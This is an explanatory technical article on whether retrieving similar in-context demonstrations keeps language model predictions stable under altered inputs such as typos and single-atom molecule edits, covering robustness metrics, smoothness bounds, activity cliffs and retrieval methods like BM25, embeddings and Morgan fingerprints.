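# Retrieving similar examples into the prompt and the stability of language model predictions

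## Retrieved examples, altered inputs and what stability means

In-context learning gets a large language model to do a task by placing a few solved examples of that task in its prompt, the text that the model receives and continues. The examples don't change the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, and their effect ends with the prompt. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, made the method widely known with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. They tested the model with an instruction alone (zero-shot), with one solved example (one-shot) and with as many as the prompt would hold, usually 10 to 100 (few-shot). On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no example, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. Fine-tuning, the older alternative, changes the weights by continuing the training on thousands of labelled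 examples for each new task.

A demonstration is an input shown in the prompt together with its answer, and the query is the input whose answer the model must predict. People often have far more solved examples than a prompt can hold, so they choose demonstrations from a stored set called the example pool. One popular method is to retrieve the examples most similar to the query, which tends to raise accuracy. Many studies measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether retrieval also keeps predictions stable when someone misspells a word in the query or swaps one atom in a molecule.

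### Fixed, random and retrieved demonstrations

In the notation of *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025), the model's answer ŷ to a query x depends on K demonstrations from a pool 𝒟:

$$\hat{y} \sim p_{\text{LM}}(\hat{y} \mid d_1, \dots, d_K, x), \qquad d_i = (x_i, y_i) \in \mathcal{D}$$

The model and the query can stay the same while the d's vary. Early users of the method kept one set of demonstrations for every query of a task, according to the survey by Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models*. They wrote the set by hand or drew it at random from training data. Suppose the task is to label product reviews, and the query is a complaint about a battery. With fixed, hand-picked demonstrations the (invented) prompt might read:

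```
Review: I love it.                        Label: positive
Review: A waste of money.                 Label: negative
Review: The battery died after two days.  Label:
```

With a random draw from the pool, the topics are whatever comes up:

```
Review: Arrived early and fits well.      Label: positive
Review: The soup tasted of tin.           Label: negative
Review: The battery died after two days.  Label:
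```

And with retrieved demonstrations:

```
Review: The battery was flat in a week.   Label: negative
Review: Two days on, battery still full.  Label: positive
Review: The battery died after two days.  Label:
```

Only the retrieved set depends on the query's content. The usual procedure, nearest-neighbour retrieval, selects the k pool examples most similar to the query under some stated measure, such as the distance between vectors that a smaller network computes from the sentences. The invented prompt also shows that a close neighbour can have the opposite label.

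In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) turned to retrieval because randomly chosen examples gave uneven results. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, four random sets of examples gave GPT-3 accuracies between 93.9% and 95.8%, but a fifth gave 86.9%. In a small test of 100 factual questions, GPT-3 answered 46% correctly with the ten nearest examples from the pool and 31% with the ten farthest.

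"Stability" in this line of work means that accuracy varies little with the choice of demonstrations. *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) uses the word in this sense when it credits retrieval with "higher stability". The benefit is real but partly trivial, because nearest-neighbour search returns the same neighbours each time for the same query, which leaves no random variation to measure, as Liu and colleagues point out. In this section, stability means that predictions hold up when someone alters the query, which the first kind of stability does not guarantee. Even with excellent demonstrations, the answer may flip when a letter is dropped from the question. An altered query may also retrieve different demonstrations, a source of instability that fixed demonstrations avoid.

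### Altered text and altered molecules

A perturbation is a controlled change to an input. Zhuo, Li and colleagues (2023) give examples for ordinary text in *On Robustness of Prompt-based Semantic Parsing with Large Pre-trained Language Model*. They used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, to translate English questions into database queries. One question, "what can you tell me about the population of missouri", had three altered versions. The first had typos, with "te11" for "tell" and a stray space inside "the". The second replaced "can" with "will" and "the" with "a". The third reworded the whole sentence to ask what information one could provide on Missouri's population. Each change altered Codex's output.

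All three are meant to keep the correct answer the same, but with text a person has to check that they do. Zhuo and colleagues generated 20 candidates for each question and each type of perturbation, kept the ten closest to the original by a similarity score, and had human experts pick the best. Even so, the phrase "a population of missouri" is slightly odd. Science questions offer clearer cases. In *Evaluating the Performance and Robustness of LLMs in Materials Science Q&A*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) converted units, since 0.1 nanometres and 1 ångström are the same length. They also replaced technical terms with synonyms and reordered sentences.

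Molecules, too, enter a language model as text, usually in SMILES, a notation that Weininger (1988) introduced as a small grammar for writing a molecular structure on one line. Letters stand for atoms, and hydrogens and single bonds are left out under the rules in *SMILES*, a chapter of the manual from the software company Daylight. Ethanol, a chain of two carbons and an oxygen, is therefore written as CCO, or as OCC when starting from the other end. Open Babel's *Representing Molecules* uses this pair to explain why chemists need a canonical form, one agreed string for each molecule.

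For molecules, experts don't need to check that a perturbation preserves the answer. The strings CCO and OCC both represent ethanol, so any question about the molecule's properties has the same answer for both. But similar strings don't reliably show how similar two molecules are. COC has the same three letters but represents dimethyl ether, a gas at room temperature. Chemists can instead compare structures by graph edit distance, the smallest number of atom and bond edits that turn one molecular graph into another. Ignoring hydrogens, the distance is zero between CCO and OCC, and one between ethanol and ethylamine (CCN), which has nitrogen in place of the oxygen.

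Suppose the question about each molecule is whether it is a liquid at 25 °C and normal pressure.

| Original | Altered | Change | Correct answer | A correct prediction should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| population of Missouri | populaton of Missouri | typo | the same | stay |
| population of Missouri | population of Mississippi | one word | a different number | change |
| CCO (ethanol) | OCC (ethanol) | spelling only | yes, still yes | stay |
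| CCO (ethanol) | CCS (ethanethiol) | one atom | yes, still yes | stay |
| CCO (ethanol) | CCN (ethylamine) | one atom | yes, now no | change |

Ethanol boils at 78 °C, ethanethiol at about 35 °C and ethylamine at about 17 °C. So two edits of the same size at the same position differ in whether they change the answer, and it is impossible to tell from the strings which one does.

When a perturbation preserves the correct answer, a prediction that was right before should stay the same. A prediction that was wrong before can also stay the same, which makes it consistent but still wrong. If the perturbation may change the correct answer, an unchanged prediction may mean the model failed to account for the edit, and checking this requires the new answer. For an edited molecule, someone has to measure or compute the property again, or already have it on record.

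Language models have trouble both with changes that should leave the answer the same and with changes that should alter it. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) reports that models reasoned inconsistently when logic problems were edited in ways that preserved the deductive outcome. *FGBench* (2025) covers questions about functional groups, the small clusters of atoms that give a molecule much of its chemical character. Current models struggled to reason about how these groups affect a molecule's properties.

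Retrieving similar demonstrations could plausibly help with one problem and worsen the other. If the demonstrations pull the prediction towards their own answers, a typo in the query does less damage. For ethylamine, though, the nearest examples in the pool may be ethanol and other small liquids, and the same pull would then lead to the wrong answer. Chemists call the extreme case an activity cliff, which is a pair of very similar molecules with very different values of a property.

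### Four measures

The simplest measure is accuracy on altered inputs, the share of perturbed queries that the model answers correctly, each judged against that query's own correct answer. It combines the model's original accuracy with how much the perturbation reduced it.

To isolate the cost, Yu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, report the attack success rate, the share of clean accuracy lost under attack:

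$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

"Clean" means on unaltered inputs. An attack is a perturbation designed to make the model fail, so the figure tends to describe bad cases more than everyday typing. The formula works for any perturbation that doesn't change the correct answer.

The two measures can rank methods in opposite orders. Take two invented methods on the same queries:

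| | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on altered inputs | Points lost | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 80% | 60% | 20 | 25% |
| Method B | 90% | 66% | 24 | 26.7% |

Method B answers more altered queries correctly than method A, 66 in a hundred against 60. But B is less stable by the relative measure, since it loses about 27% of its clean accuracy (from 90 to 66) while A loses 25% (from 80 to 60). B is the better choice for getting the most right answers from misspelt queries. The relative loss can matter to someone who has checked a system on clean inputs and needs those results to carry over to messy ones.

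This happens with real figures too. Yu and colleagues tested LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With random demonstrations, clean accuracy was 53.63%, and an attack that swaps in words plausible in context had a success rate of 40.85%. With demonstrations from one of the retrievers, clean accuracy rose to 57.8% and the attack success rate to 43.27%. Accuracy under attack was therefore about 31.7% with random demonstrations and 32.8% with retrieved ones, so retrieval was slightly more accurate under attack but somewhat less stable. Both accuracies under attack are poor, because guessing among three labels gets about a third right. The attack success rate doesn't show this, since a method that guesses from the start has almost no accuracy above chance to lose and can look very stable.

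Both measures also obscure how many answers changed in each direction. Suppose method A answers 80 of 100 queries correctly before the perturbation and 60 afterwards. Either 20 right answers became wrong, or 30 right answers became wrong and 10 wrong answers became right. The attack success rate is 25% in both cases. Zhuo and colleagues report a figure that separates them, which they call robust accuracy. It is the share of queries answered correctly before the perturbation that the model still answers correctly afterwards, which is 60/80, or 75%, in the first case and 50/80, or 62.5%, in the second.

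The rate of changed predictions counts every query whose prediction differs before and after the perturbation, whether or not either prediction is correct. If method A is tested on 100 queries, the rate is at least 20% if 20 answers turn wrong, and at least 40% if 30 turn wrong and 10 turn right. When the prediction is a number, such as a boiling point, researchers must first define how large a shift counts as a change. The rate is easy to use because it can be calculated without knowing the correct answers.

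*Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026), a paper on medical records, uses a closely related measure, the share of predictions that stay the same. The researchers made 100 variants of each sampled input through one or two small edits, such as synonyms, abbreviations, inserted tokens and the character errors that scanning produces. They labeled an input "certified" only if a statistical lower bound on the unchanged share reached 1 − α, where α is the tolerance they had set. With α at 0.05, an input fails if even one prediction changes, because their formula gives a lower bound of about 96.4% when all 100 predictions agree and about 94.6% when 99 do. They tested only 20 inputs for the large language model and 30 for BERT, an older type of model, and call the resulting rates descriptive.

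A low rate of changed predictions proves little on its own, because a program that answers "positive" to every input has a rate of zero. Wang and colleagues found similar behavior in a model that predicted the strength of steels from their composition. When its prompt contained dissimilar demonstrations, the model could give identical outputs for different inputs. When perturbations change the correct answer, the rate therefore has to be reported alongside accuracy.

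The remaining measure concerns distance. The reliable range is how far one can change an input before predictions fall below a stated standard. If Acc(r) is accuracy after r edits and τ is the standard, then

$$r^{*} = \max\{\, r : \text{Acc}(r') \ge \tau \ \text{ for every } r' \le r \,\}$$

Suppose accuracy is 90% with no edits, 82% after one, 71% after two and 55% after three. With a standard of 80% the reliable range is one edit, and with 70% it is two, so the range is only meaningful if the standard is stated. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this kind of range a "local trust region" in *Do LLMs Truly Generalize in the Molecular Domain?*. They edited molecules from the training data by a controlled graph edit distance and found that a single edit could cause a substantial drop in performance.

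This measure suits molecules because edits to a graph can be counted, whereas text has no agreed unit of change. When Zhuo and colleagues tested Codex without demonstrations, typos in two words lowered its accuracy on a set of geography questions from 57.14% to 53.85%, while a paraphrase lowered it to 31.87%. A human reader may consider a paraphrase the smaller change, but it evidently affects Codex more. Ranges for text therefore make sense only within one type of perturbation.

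### The comparison that the question needs

Testing whether similar examples stabilise predictions requires running the same model on the same perturbations with retrieved demonstrations, with random ones and with none. Random demonstrations separate the effect of similarity from the effect of having any examples at all. If predictions are more stable with retrieved examples than with random ones, comparing both with the run without demonstrations shows whether the retrieved examples made the model more stable or the random ones made it less stable.

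The two runs that include demonstrations should also use the same number of them, the same layout and the same ordering rule. Luo and colleagues cite work in which changing only the order moved performance from near-random to state of the art on some tasks. A single random draw of demonstrations is also not enough, since the best and worst draws on SST-2 differed by nine points.

The meaning of "the same perturbations" depends on the test. An attack that searches for damaging changes against each method separately will produce different altered inputs for each, which is a fair test of an adversary with a fixed budget. For ordinary typos, it is cleaner to prepare one set of altered queries in advance and give it to every method.

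Existing studies tend to lack one part of this design. In their main results, Yu and colleagues compared retrieved demonstrations with random ones under attack, but did not include the model without demonstrations. Zhuo and colleagues tested Codex without demonstrations and with demonstrations chosen in several ways, but not by nearest-neighbour retrieval. Wang and colleagues compared random, nearest and farthest demonstrations on the same models, but only for unaltered steel compositions. They tested altered questions only without demonstrations.

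## Why similar inputs should have similar answers, and when they do not

Retrieved demonstrations can do better than random ones only if an example's closeness to the query carries some information about the query's answer. Chemists make this kind of assumption about molecules. They call it the similarity principle (or similar property principle), which holds that similar molecules tend to have similar properties. The usual citation is *Concepts and Applications of Molecular Similarity*, a 1990 book by Mark Johnson and Gerald Maggiora. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *When Molecular Similarity Works* that the principle underlies most models that predict molecular properties. Drug chemists also rely on it when they make close relatives of a promising compound, expecting most of them to behave much like the original.

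This tendency has many exceptions. Maggiora himself published *On Outliers and Activity Cliffs: Why QSAR Often Disappoints* in 2006. QSAR stands for quantitative structure–activity relationships, the practice of predicting a molecule's effects from its structure.

The same idea appears in statistics as nearest-neighbour prediction, which finds the stored examples closest to a query and copies or averages their answers, with no training step. Cover and Hart proved in 1967 that, as the number of examples grows without limit, copying the label of the single nearest example has an error rate at most twice that of the best possible classifier. The proof needs neighbours that get arbitrarily close to the query, which a real, finite pool of examples doesn't provide. With such a pool, accuracy depends on how fast the answer changes with distance.

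### A bound on the error of a borrowed answer

The smoothness condition puts a limit on that speed:

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L \cdot d(x, x')$$

The two inputs are x and x′, and f(x) and f(x′) are their correct answers, written as numbers. The bars give the size of the difference, ignoring its sign. The distance between the inputs is d(x, x′), and the constant L is the most the answer can change per unit of distance. If someone predicts the answer for x by copying the answer for its neighbour x′, the left-hand side is the error, so the error is at most L times the distance.

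For molecules, a common distance is one minus the Tanimoto similarity, which is the number of structural features that two molecules share divided by the number that either has. Two molecules that share 40 features out of 50 have a similarity of 0.8 and a distance of 0.2. Take solubility in water as the property, on the usual logarithmic scale where one unit is a factor of ten. For three invented values of L, the copied answer can be wrong by at most:

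| | Distance 0.1 | Distance 0.2 | Distance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 2 | 0.2 (factor of 1.6) | 0.4 (factor of 2.5) | 1.0 (factor of 10) |
| L = 5 | 0.5 (factor of 3.2) | 1.0 (factor of 10) | 2.5 (factor of 316) |
| L = 10 | 1.0 (factor of 10) | 2.0 (factor of 100) | 5.0 (factor of 100,000) |

In the top left corner, a neighbour's answer is nearly as good as a measurement. The bound in the bottom right is too loose to be useful, although the actual error may still be small.

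Retrieval usually returns several neighbours. If a prediction is a weighted average of their answers, with weights wᵢ that are positive and add up to one, the bound becomes

$$\Big|\sum_i w_i f(x_i) - f(x)\Big| \le L \sum_i w_i\, d(x, x_i)$$

Three neighbours at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 with equal weights have an average distance of 0.27. With L = 2, the bound is 0.53, compared with 0.2 for the nearest neighbour alone. So on perfectly measured data, a second neighbour can only loosen the guarantee. Averaging is still useful because measurements contain errors. If each stored value has an independent random error of 0.6, the average of three has an error of about 0.35. The best number of neighbours therefore depends on whether noise or distance is the bigger problem.

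The same inequality covers altered queries. Suppose an edit moves the query a distance δ, from x to x̃, while the prediction still comes from the old neighbour z. The distance to z grows by at most δ, so the error is at most L·(d(x, z) + δ). To keep it within a tolerance t, it is enough that

$$\delta \le \frac{t}{L} - d(x, z)$$

With a tolerance of 1.0 and a neighbour at distance 0.2, the guarantee still holds if the query moves by up to 0.3 when L = 2, but it allows no movement when L = 5. This allowed movement is a worst-case version of the reliable range, and it shrinks when the task is steep or when the pool has nothing close to the query.

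A typo, by contrast, does not change the correct answer. If the search still returns the same neighbour, the answer borrowed from it is exactly as good as before, however much the typo changes the text.

When answers are labels and two inputs at distance d have the labels 0 and 1, the condition requires L to be at least 1/d, which grows without limit as the inputs get closer. The two battery reviews in the invented prompt above, one positive and one negative, are such a pair. One solution is to apply the condition to the probability of a label, which can change gradually even when the label flips.

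Whether similar inputs have similar answers also depends on the task. The populations of Missouri and Mississippi differ by millions, so a question about one state's population, even with its answer, doesn't help a model give the number for the other. But if the task is to translate the question into a database query, the two correct outputs differ only in the name of the state, and each pair of question and query is close to an ideal example for the other.

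### How far neighbours get by themselves

In *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) compared their language models with a plain nearest-neighbour predictor. It averages the known values of the k most similar of 1,000 training molecules, weighted by Tanimoto similarity. They tested it on 150 other molecules from each of three data sets. Delaney (also called ESOL) contains measured solubilities. Lipophilicity contains measurements of how a compound divides between water and octanol, an oily alcohol. QM7 contains computed atomization energies, the energy needed to separate a molecule into its atoms.

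| Correlation with true values | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 40 | k = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney solubility | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Lipophilicity | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| QM7 energy | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

With five neighbours (k = 5), a straight-line fit accounts for about 66% of the variation for solubility, 24% for lipophilicity and 28% for QM7. These percentages are the squares of the correlations.

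Small differences in the table mean little. For their language-model runs on the same test molecules, Busch and colleagues computed 95% confidence intervals that were typically 13 points wide on Delaney and around 30 on lipophilicity, and the baseline results are unlikely to be much more certain. The dip from 0.49 to 0.43 on lipophilicity could easily be chance. The gap between solubility and lipophilicity is harder to attribute to chance, though some of it may come from the measure. A wide spread of values makes a high correlation easier to get, and the solubilities in Delaney span about 13 logarithmic units while the lipophilicity values span only about six. Correlation is also unaffected by errors of scale or offset, so these figures can't replace the absolute errors that the smoothness bound is about.

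One of their control experiments comes close to changing L on its own. They kept the Delaney molecules but passed the solubilities through a sine wave with two full periods:

$$\tilde{y} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sin(4\pi u) + 1\right) \times 100$$

where u is the solubility rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The molecules and the distances between them are the same as before. The new target, however, changes up to 2π (about 6.3) times as fast as a plain rescaling to the range 0–100 would. The correlation of the nearest-neighbour baseline fell from 0.81 to 0.49. The language models in the study beat the baseline on this version, so they evidently did something other than average by Tanimoto similarity.

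QM7 shows that a property can be easy to predict and still a poor match for a given distance. Busch and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients, to counts of the characters in each molecule's SMILES string. With 1,000 training molecules, its correlation on QM7 was 0.90, well above anything nearest neighbours achieved. The energy depends heavily on how many atoms of each kind a molecule has. Tanimoto similarity is based on which structural features two molecules share, so a molecule's nearest neighbours can differ from it in size, and that may be why averaging 40 of them worked better than copying one. A distance based on composition would probably make QM7 look much smoother. There is less reason to expect this for Lipophilicity, where the character counts reached a correlation of only 0.40. On Delaney they reached 0.89, so even where nearest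 neighbours do well, they aren't the best use of 1,000 examples.

Similarity between molecules is only a partial guide to their potency as drugs. In *Similarity-Quantized Relative Difference Learning for Improved Molecular Activity Prediction*, Zadorozhny, Chuang and colleagues (2025) tested a predictor that copies the value of the single nearest neighbour on 30 sets of potency measurements. Its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.66 with the true values and an average error of 0.69 logarithmic units, or roughly a factor of five. A random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, achieved 0.80 and 0.54. On five of the team's own drug projects at Genentech, the rank correlation was 0.52 for copying and 0.70 for the forest.

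Zadorozhny and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict the difference in potency between two molecules, and varied how far apart the molecules in a training pair could be. Adding pairs up to a certain distance reduced the error, but adding more distant pairs increased it again. This fits the smoothness picture, in which a distant example provides little information about the query.

### Activity cliffs

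Copying a neighbour's value fails worst at an activity cliff, where two nearly identical molecules have very different values. The cut-offs for a cliff vary, but in the potency data that Zadorozhny and colleagues used, two molecules form a cliff if they are more than 90% similar (in substructure, scaffold or SMILES string) and their activities differ more than tenfold.

Guha and Van Drie proposed a continuous measure in 2008, the structure–activity landscape index:

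$$\text{SALI}_{ij} = \frac{|A_i - A_j|}{1 - \text{sim}(i, j)}$$

Aᵢ and Aⱼ are the activities of molecules i and j, normally on a logarithmic scale, and sim(i, j) is their similarity between 0 and 1. Two invented compounds with activities of 8.5 and 6.5, a hundredfold difference, and a similarity of 0.9 have an index of 2.0 / (1 − 0.9) = 20. With a similarity of 0.5, the same difference in activity would give 2.0 / (1 − 0.5) = 4, which is unremarkable. Any pair that meets the 90% and tenfold cut-offs has an index above 10, provided the formula uses the same similarity measure as the cut-off.

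With distance defined as one minus similarity, the index is the slope between two molecules, and the largest index in a data set is the smallest L for which the smoothness bound holds on that data. A single pair with an index of 20 therefore raises L to at least 20. At a distance of 0.2, the bound then guarantees only that two molecules differ by no more than four logarithmic units, which is too loose to be useful, even though most molecules may have neighbours with similar values. Retrieval depends on the typical slope around a query and on how often steep slopes occur.

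At very high similarity, even a small difference in activity can make the index large. A difference of 0.3 in measured activity can be ordinary experimental error, but at a similarity of 0.98 it gives an index of 15. If the similarity measure scores two different molecules as identical but their activities differ, the index is infinite and no value of L is large enough.

Cliffs under a strict definition appear to be rare. In *Towards Generalist Models for Molecular Property Prediction*, Le, Dey and colleagues (2026) examined 10,498 test molecules from 13 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a compound causes mutations, and found 97 pairs with a Tanimoto similarity above 0.8 and opposite labels. Those pairs involve at most 194 molecules, under 2% of the total. Close neighbours could still mislead more than 2% of the time, since most molecules may have no neighbour that close, and Le and colleagues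 don't give the number of equally similar pairs with the same label. They also compared test molecules only with one another, whereas retrieval compares a query with a pool that is often much larger.

A model can get these pairs right. A decision tree that counts functional groups failed to separate 55 of the 97 pairs. Le and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models on SMILES strings alone, which labelled both molecules correctly in 22 and 21 of those 55. With the functional groups and the tree's rules written into the prompts, the figures rose to 34 and 38. So the structure often contains enough information to tell the two molecules apart, even when an overall similarity score doesn't show the difference.

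### What cliffs do to prediction error

Hu and colleagues tested whether cliffs cause errors. They scored pairs of molecules by combining their similarity with the rank of their property difference, so similar molecules with very different values scored high, and they called the highest-scoring pairs cliff pairs. They divided each data set so that no cliff pair had both molecules in the test set and as many cliff pairs as possible had one molecule in the training set and one in the test set. They then sorted the test molecules into four groups according to each molecule's most severe cliff partner in the training data. If cliffs cause errors, the error should rise from the first group to the fourth.

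They trained five neural networks built for molecular structures (none of them a language model) on three electronic properties from QM9, a large set of computed values, and on three small sets of measurements. Some of the average errors were:

| Property | Model | Mildest group | Most severe group | Ratio | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orbital energy (HOMO), meV | GotenNet | 11.14 | 28.96 | 2.60 | 18.97 |
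| Orbital energy (HOMO), meV | ViSNet | 17.76 | 22.85 | 1.29 | 20.04 |
| Lipophilicity, log units | Uni-Mol | 0.343 | 0.614 | 1.79 | 0.503 |
| Lipophilicity, log units | GotenNet | 0.453 | 0.620 | 1.37 | 0.515 |

In the first two rows, GotenNet has a lower overall error than ViSNet, but ViSNet is clearly better on the most severe group, which the overall average doesn't show. For all five models and all three QM9 properties, the error was at least 15% higher in the most severe group than in the mildest.

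The QM9 results are probably not about cliffs, though. Hu and colleagues report that the average Tanimoto similarity of the cliff pairs ranges from 0.04 in the mildest group to 0.11 in the most severe. Nobody would retrieve molecules this different as examples for each other. The rising error may only reflect that molecules with extreme values are hard to predict.

The lipophilicity results are better evidence. Across the groups, the average similarity of the pairs ranges from 0.66 to 0.78, and the average difference from 1.70 to 2.07 logarithmic units. Dividing the average difference by one minus the average similarity gives a landscape index of about 5 for the mildest group and 9 for the most severe. All five models made their largest errors on the most severe group, 37% to 79% above those on the mildest. However, the test set is small, and the paper gives its size as 451 molecules in one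 place and 630 in another.

The pattern was weaker for solubility, where every model did worst on the third group instead of the fourth. On FreeSolv, a small dataset of energies for dissolving molecules in water, three of the five models had lower errors on the most severe group than on the mildest, but Hu and colleagues had only 19 cliff pairs for this dataset.

Retraining a model can avoid part of the damage. When Hu and colleagues gave extra weight in training to molecules whose values disagree with their neighbours', the ratio for Uni-Mol on lipophilicity fell from 1.78 to 1.25, and its overall error fell by about 10%. On cliff molecules in Zadorozhny and colleagues' potency data, the rank correlation fell from 0.66 to 0.57 for the copied neighbour and from 0.80 to 0.72 for the random forest. These similar drops suggest that the difficulty comes more from the data than from a defect specific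 to neighbour-based methods.

### Which tasks give retrieval something to work with

Anyone with a pool of answered examples can test whether similar inputs have similar answers before using a language model. They can hide each example's answer in turn and predict it once from its nearest neighbours and once from randomly chosen examples. If the neighbours do no better, the similarity measure carries no usable information about the answer, and retrieved examples can help only in other ways, such as by showing the expected format.

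By this standard, solubility is a good candidate for retrieval, and potency is a reasonable one with occasional large errors. Lipophilicity is a much weaker candidate. For QM7 energies, it makes sense to change the distance measure first, perhaps to one that compares the number and kind of atoms. Text tasks vary just as much. Translating questions into database queries suits retrieval because similar questions need similar queries. Judging sentiment suits it less when the measure matches reviews by topic, since two reviews about batteries can express opposite opinions.

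When inputs are altered, how sharply the answer changes with the input matters more than the average score. If someone swaps an atom and the solubility shifts by 0.2 units, demonstrations chosen for the original molecule are still nearly right for the new one. But if the swap crosses a cliff, where a small structural change causes a large change in solubility, the same demonstrations support an answer that is off by a factor of ten or more.

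## How similar examples are found, and whether an altered input finds the same ones

The retriever, the program that picks the demonstrations, searches with whatever text the user supplies. A typo in the query can therefore make it miss examples whose answers would have helped, and can also mislead the model, which reads the same misspelt word.

### From the query to the prompt

Nearest-neighbour retrieval takes five steps:

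1. Represent the query in a form that a program can compare, such as a list of words, a vector or a set of structural features. The retriever has already done this for the pool.
2. Score every pool example by its similarity to the query.
3. Keep the k examples with the highest scores.
4. Put them in order. One common choice is to place the most similar example last, right before the query.
5. Write the examples and their answers into the prompt, followed by the query.

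Altering the query changes the scores in step 2, and a small change is enough to replace an example that only just made the top k. Even if the same k examples are retrieved, the model receives a different prompt if their order changes.

### Words in common

BM25 is a long-established formula for scoring texts by the words they share. Abdallah, Holdcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?*, give it as

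$$s(q,d) = \sum_{t \in q} \text{IDF}(t) \cdot \frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

The sum runs over the words t of the query q. For a pool example d, f(t,d) is the number of times t occurs in d, |d| is its length and avgdl is the average length in the pool. IDF, or inverse document frequency, gives more weight to words that few examples contain. The constant k₁ limits how much repetition counts, and b sets the penalty for length.

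Take four of the invented reviews from the battery example as the whole pool, with k₁ = 0.9, b = 0.4 and a common version of IDF. The query is "The battery died after two days", first spelt correctly and then with "batery":

| Pool example | Score, correct spelling | Score, "batery" |
|---|---|---|
| Two days on, battery still full. | 3.08 | 2.39 |
| The battery was flat in a week. | 1.33 | 0.67 |
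| The soup tasted of tin. | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Arrived early and fits well. | 0 | 0 |

With k = 2, the correct query retrieves both battery reviews. If the query is missing one letter, the soup review moves into second place, although it shares only the word "the" with the query. Many systems ignore words like "the", in which case the soup review and the second battery review would tie at zero. BM25 also misses synonyms, so it would not match "power pack" in a review to "battery" in the query.

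### Vectors for whole sentences

Sentence embeddings avoid much of this. A neural network turns each text into a vector, and the retriever compares two vectors a and b by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Developers train these networks to give texts with related meanings vectors that point in similar directions, so "power pack" can match "battery". But texts with similar vectors can still have opposite answers, as the two battery reviews do. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared film-review sentences with versions edited to reverse the sentiment, for example by changing "can say" to "can't say". The average cosine between the vectors of the two versions was 0.919.

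That number is hard to interpret alone, because some embedding models give almost any two texts a high cosine. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, trained one small embedding model in two ways. The average cosine between documents was 0.801 in one version and 0.139 in the other, but both retrieved equally well on a set of financial questions. Retrieval depends on whether a wrong example scores higher than a right one.

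### Shared pieces of a molecule

For molecules, the usual representation is a Morgan fingerprint. It lists the kinds of atom in the molecule, each with its surroundings out to a set number of bonds, called the radius. A radius of two is common, but a radius of one is easier to work through by hand. Ethanol (CCO) then has six features:

- the three groups CH₃, CH₂ and OH
- CH₃ attached to CH₂
- CH₂ between CH₃ and OH
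- OH attached to CH₂

Suppose the pool contains 1-propanol (CCCO), which has one more carbon and seven features. Five of them also occur in ethanol: the three groups, CH₃ attached to CH₂, and OH attached to CH₂. Now replace ethanol's oxygen with nitrogen to get ethylamine (CCN). Three of its six features contain the nitrogen, and only the other three occur in 1-propanol. The Tanimoto similarity to 1-propanol, before and after the edit, is

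$$\frac{5}{6+7-5} = 0.63 \qquad\qquad \frac{3}{6+7-3} = 0.30$$

If the pool also contains propylamine (CCCN), it has the same two values in reverse, 0.30 before the edit and 0.63 after. Changing one atom therefore changes the nearest neighbour from an alcohol to an amine. The new neighbour is chemically more appropriate, but it doesn't help with the earlier question of whether the molecule is a liquid at 25 °C, because propylamine is a liquid at that temperature and ethylamine isn't.

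Such a large drop in similarity is typical only of tiny molecules. If an edit replaces four of a molecule's 50 features, the edited molecule's similarity to the original is 46/54, or about 0.85.

"Structurally similar" here means sharing many small pieces, regardless of how often each piece occurs or how the pieces are arranged over longer distances. For example, 1-decanol and 1-octadecanol are straight chains of 10 and 18 carbons with an OH group at one end. An ordinary fingerprint that records only which features are present, with a radius of one or two, gives them a similarity of exactly 1, although at 25 °C the first is a liquid and the second is a waxy solid.

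Fingerprints have a clear advantage for stability because they come from the molecular graph, so CCO and OCC have the same fingerprint and retrieve the same examples. A retriever that embeds the SMILES string as text doesn't guarantee this. *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (2026) reports that different spellings of one molecule shift a chemical language model's internal representations. In *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), a model fine-tuned on one spelling per molecule gave different predictions for equivalent strings, and training it on randomised spellings removed much of this inconsistency. Neither result tests retrieval, but a retriever built on such representations could well rank neighbours differently for CCO and OCC.

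### Graph vectors and a diversity rule

Al Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *GAMIC*, argue that fingerprints don't adequately capture a molecule's global structure. Their retriever passes the molecular graph through a neural network that twice updates each atom's vector using its neighbours' vectors, then averages the atom vectors into one for the whole molecule. They train the network to place this vector close to a vector for the molecule's written description and far from the vectors for other molecules' descriptions. They still use fingerprints during training to pick out similar molecules whose descriptions should also count as matches.

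Two rounds of updates carry information only two bonds from each atom, no farther than a standard fingerprint reaches. The averaging may matter more, because it reflects how often each kind of local surroundings occurs, not just whether it is present.

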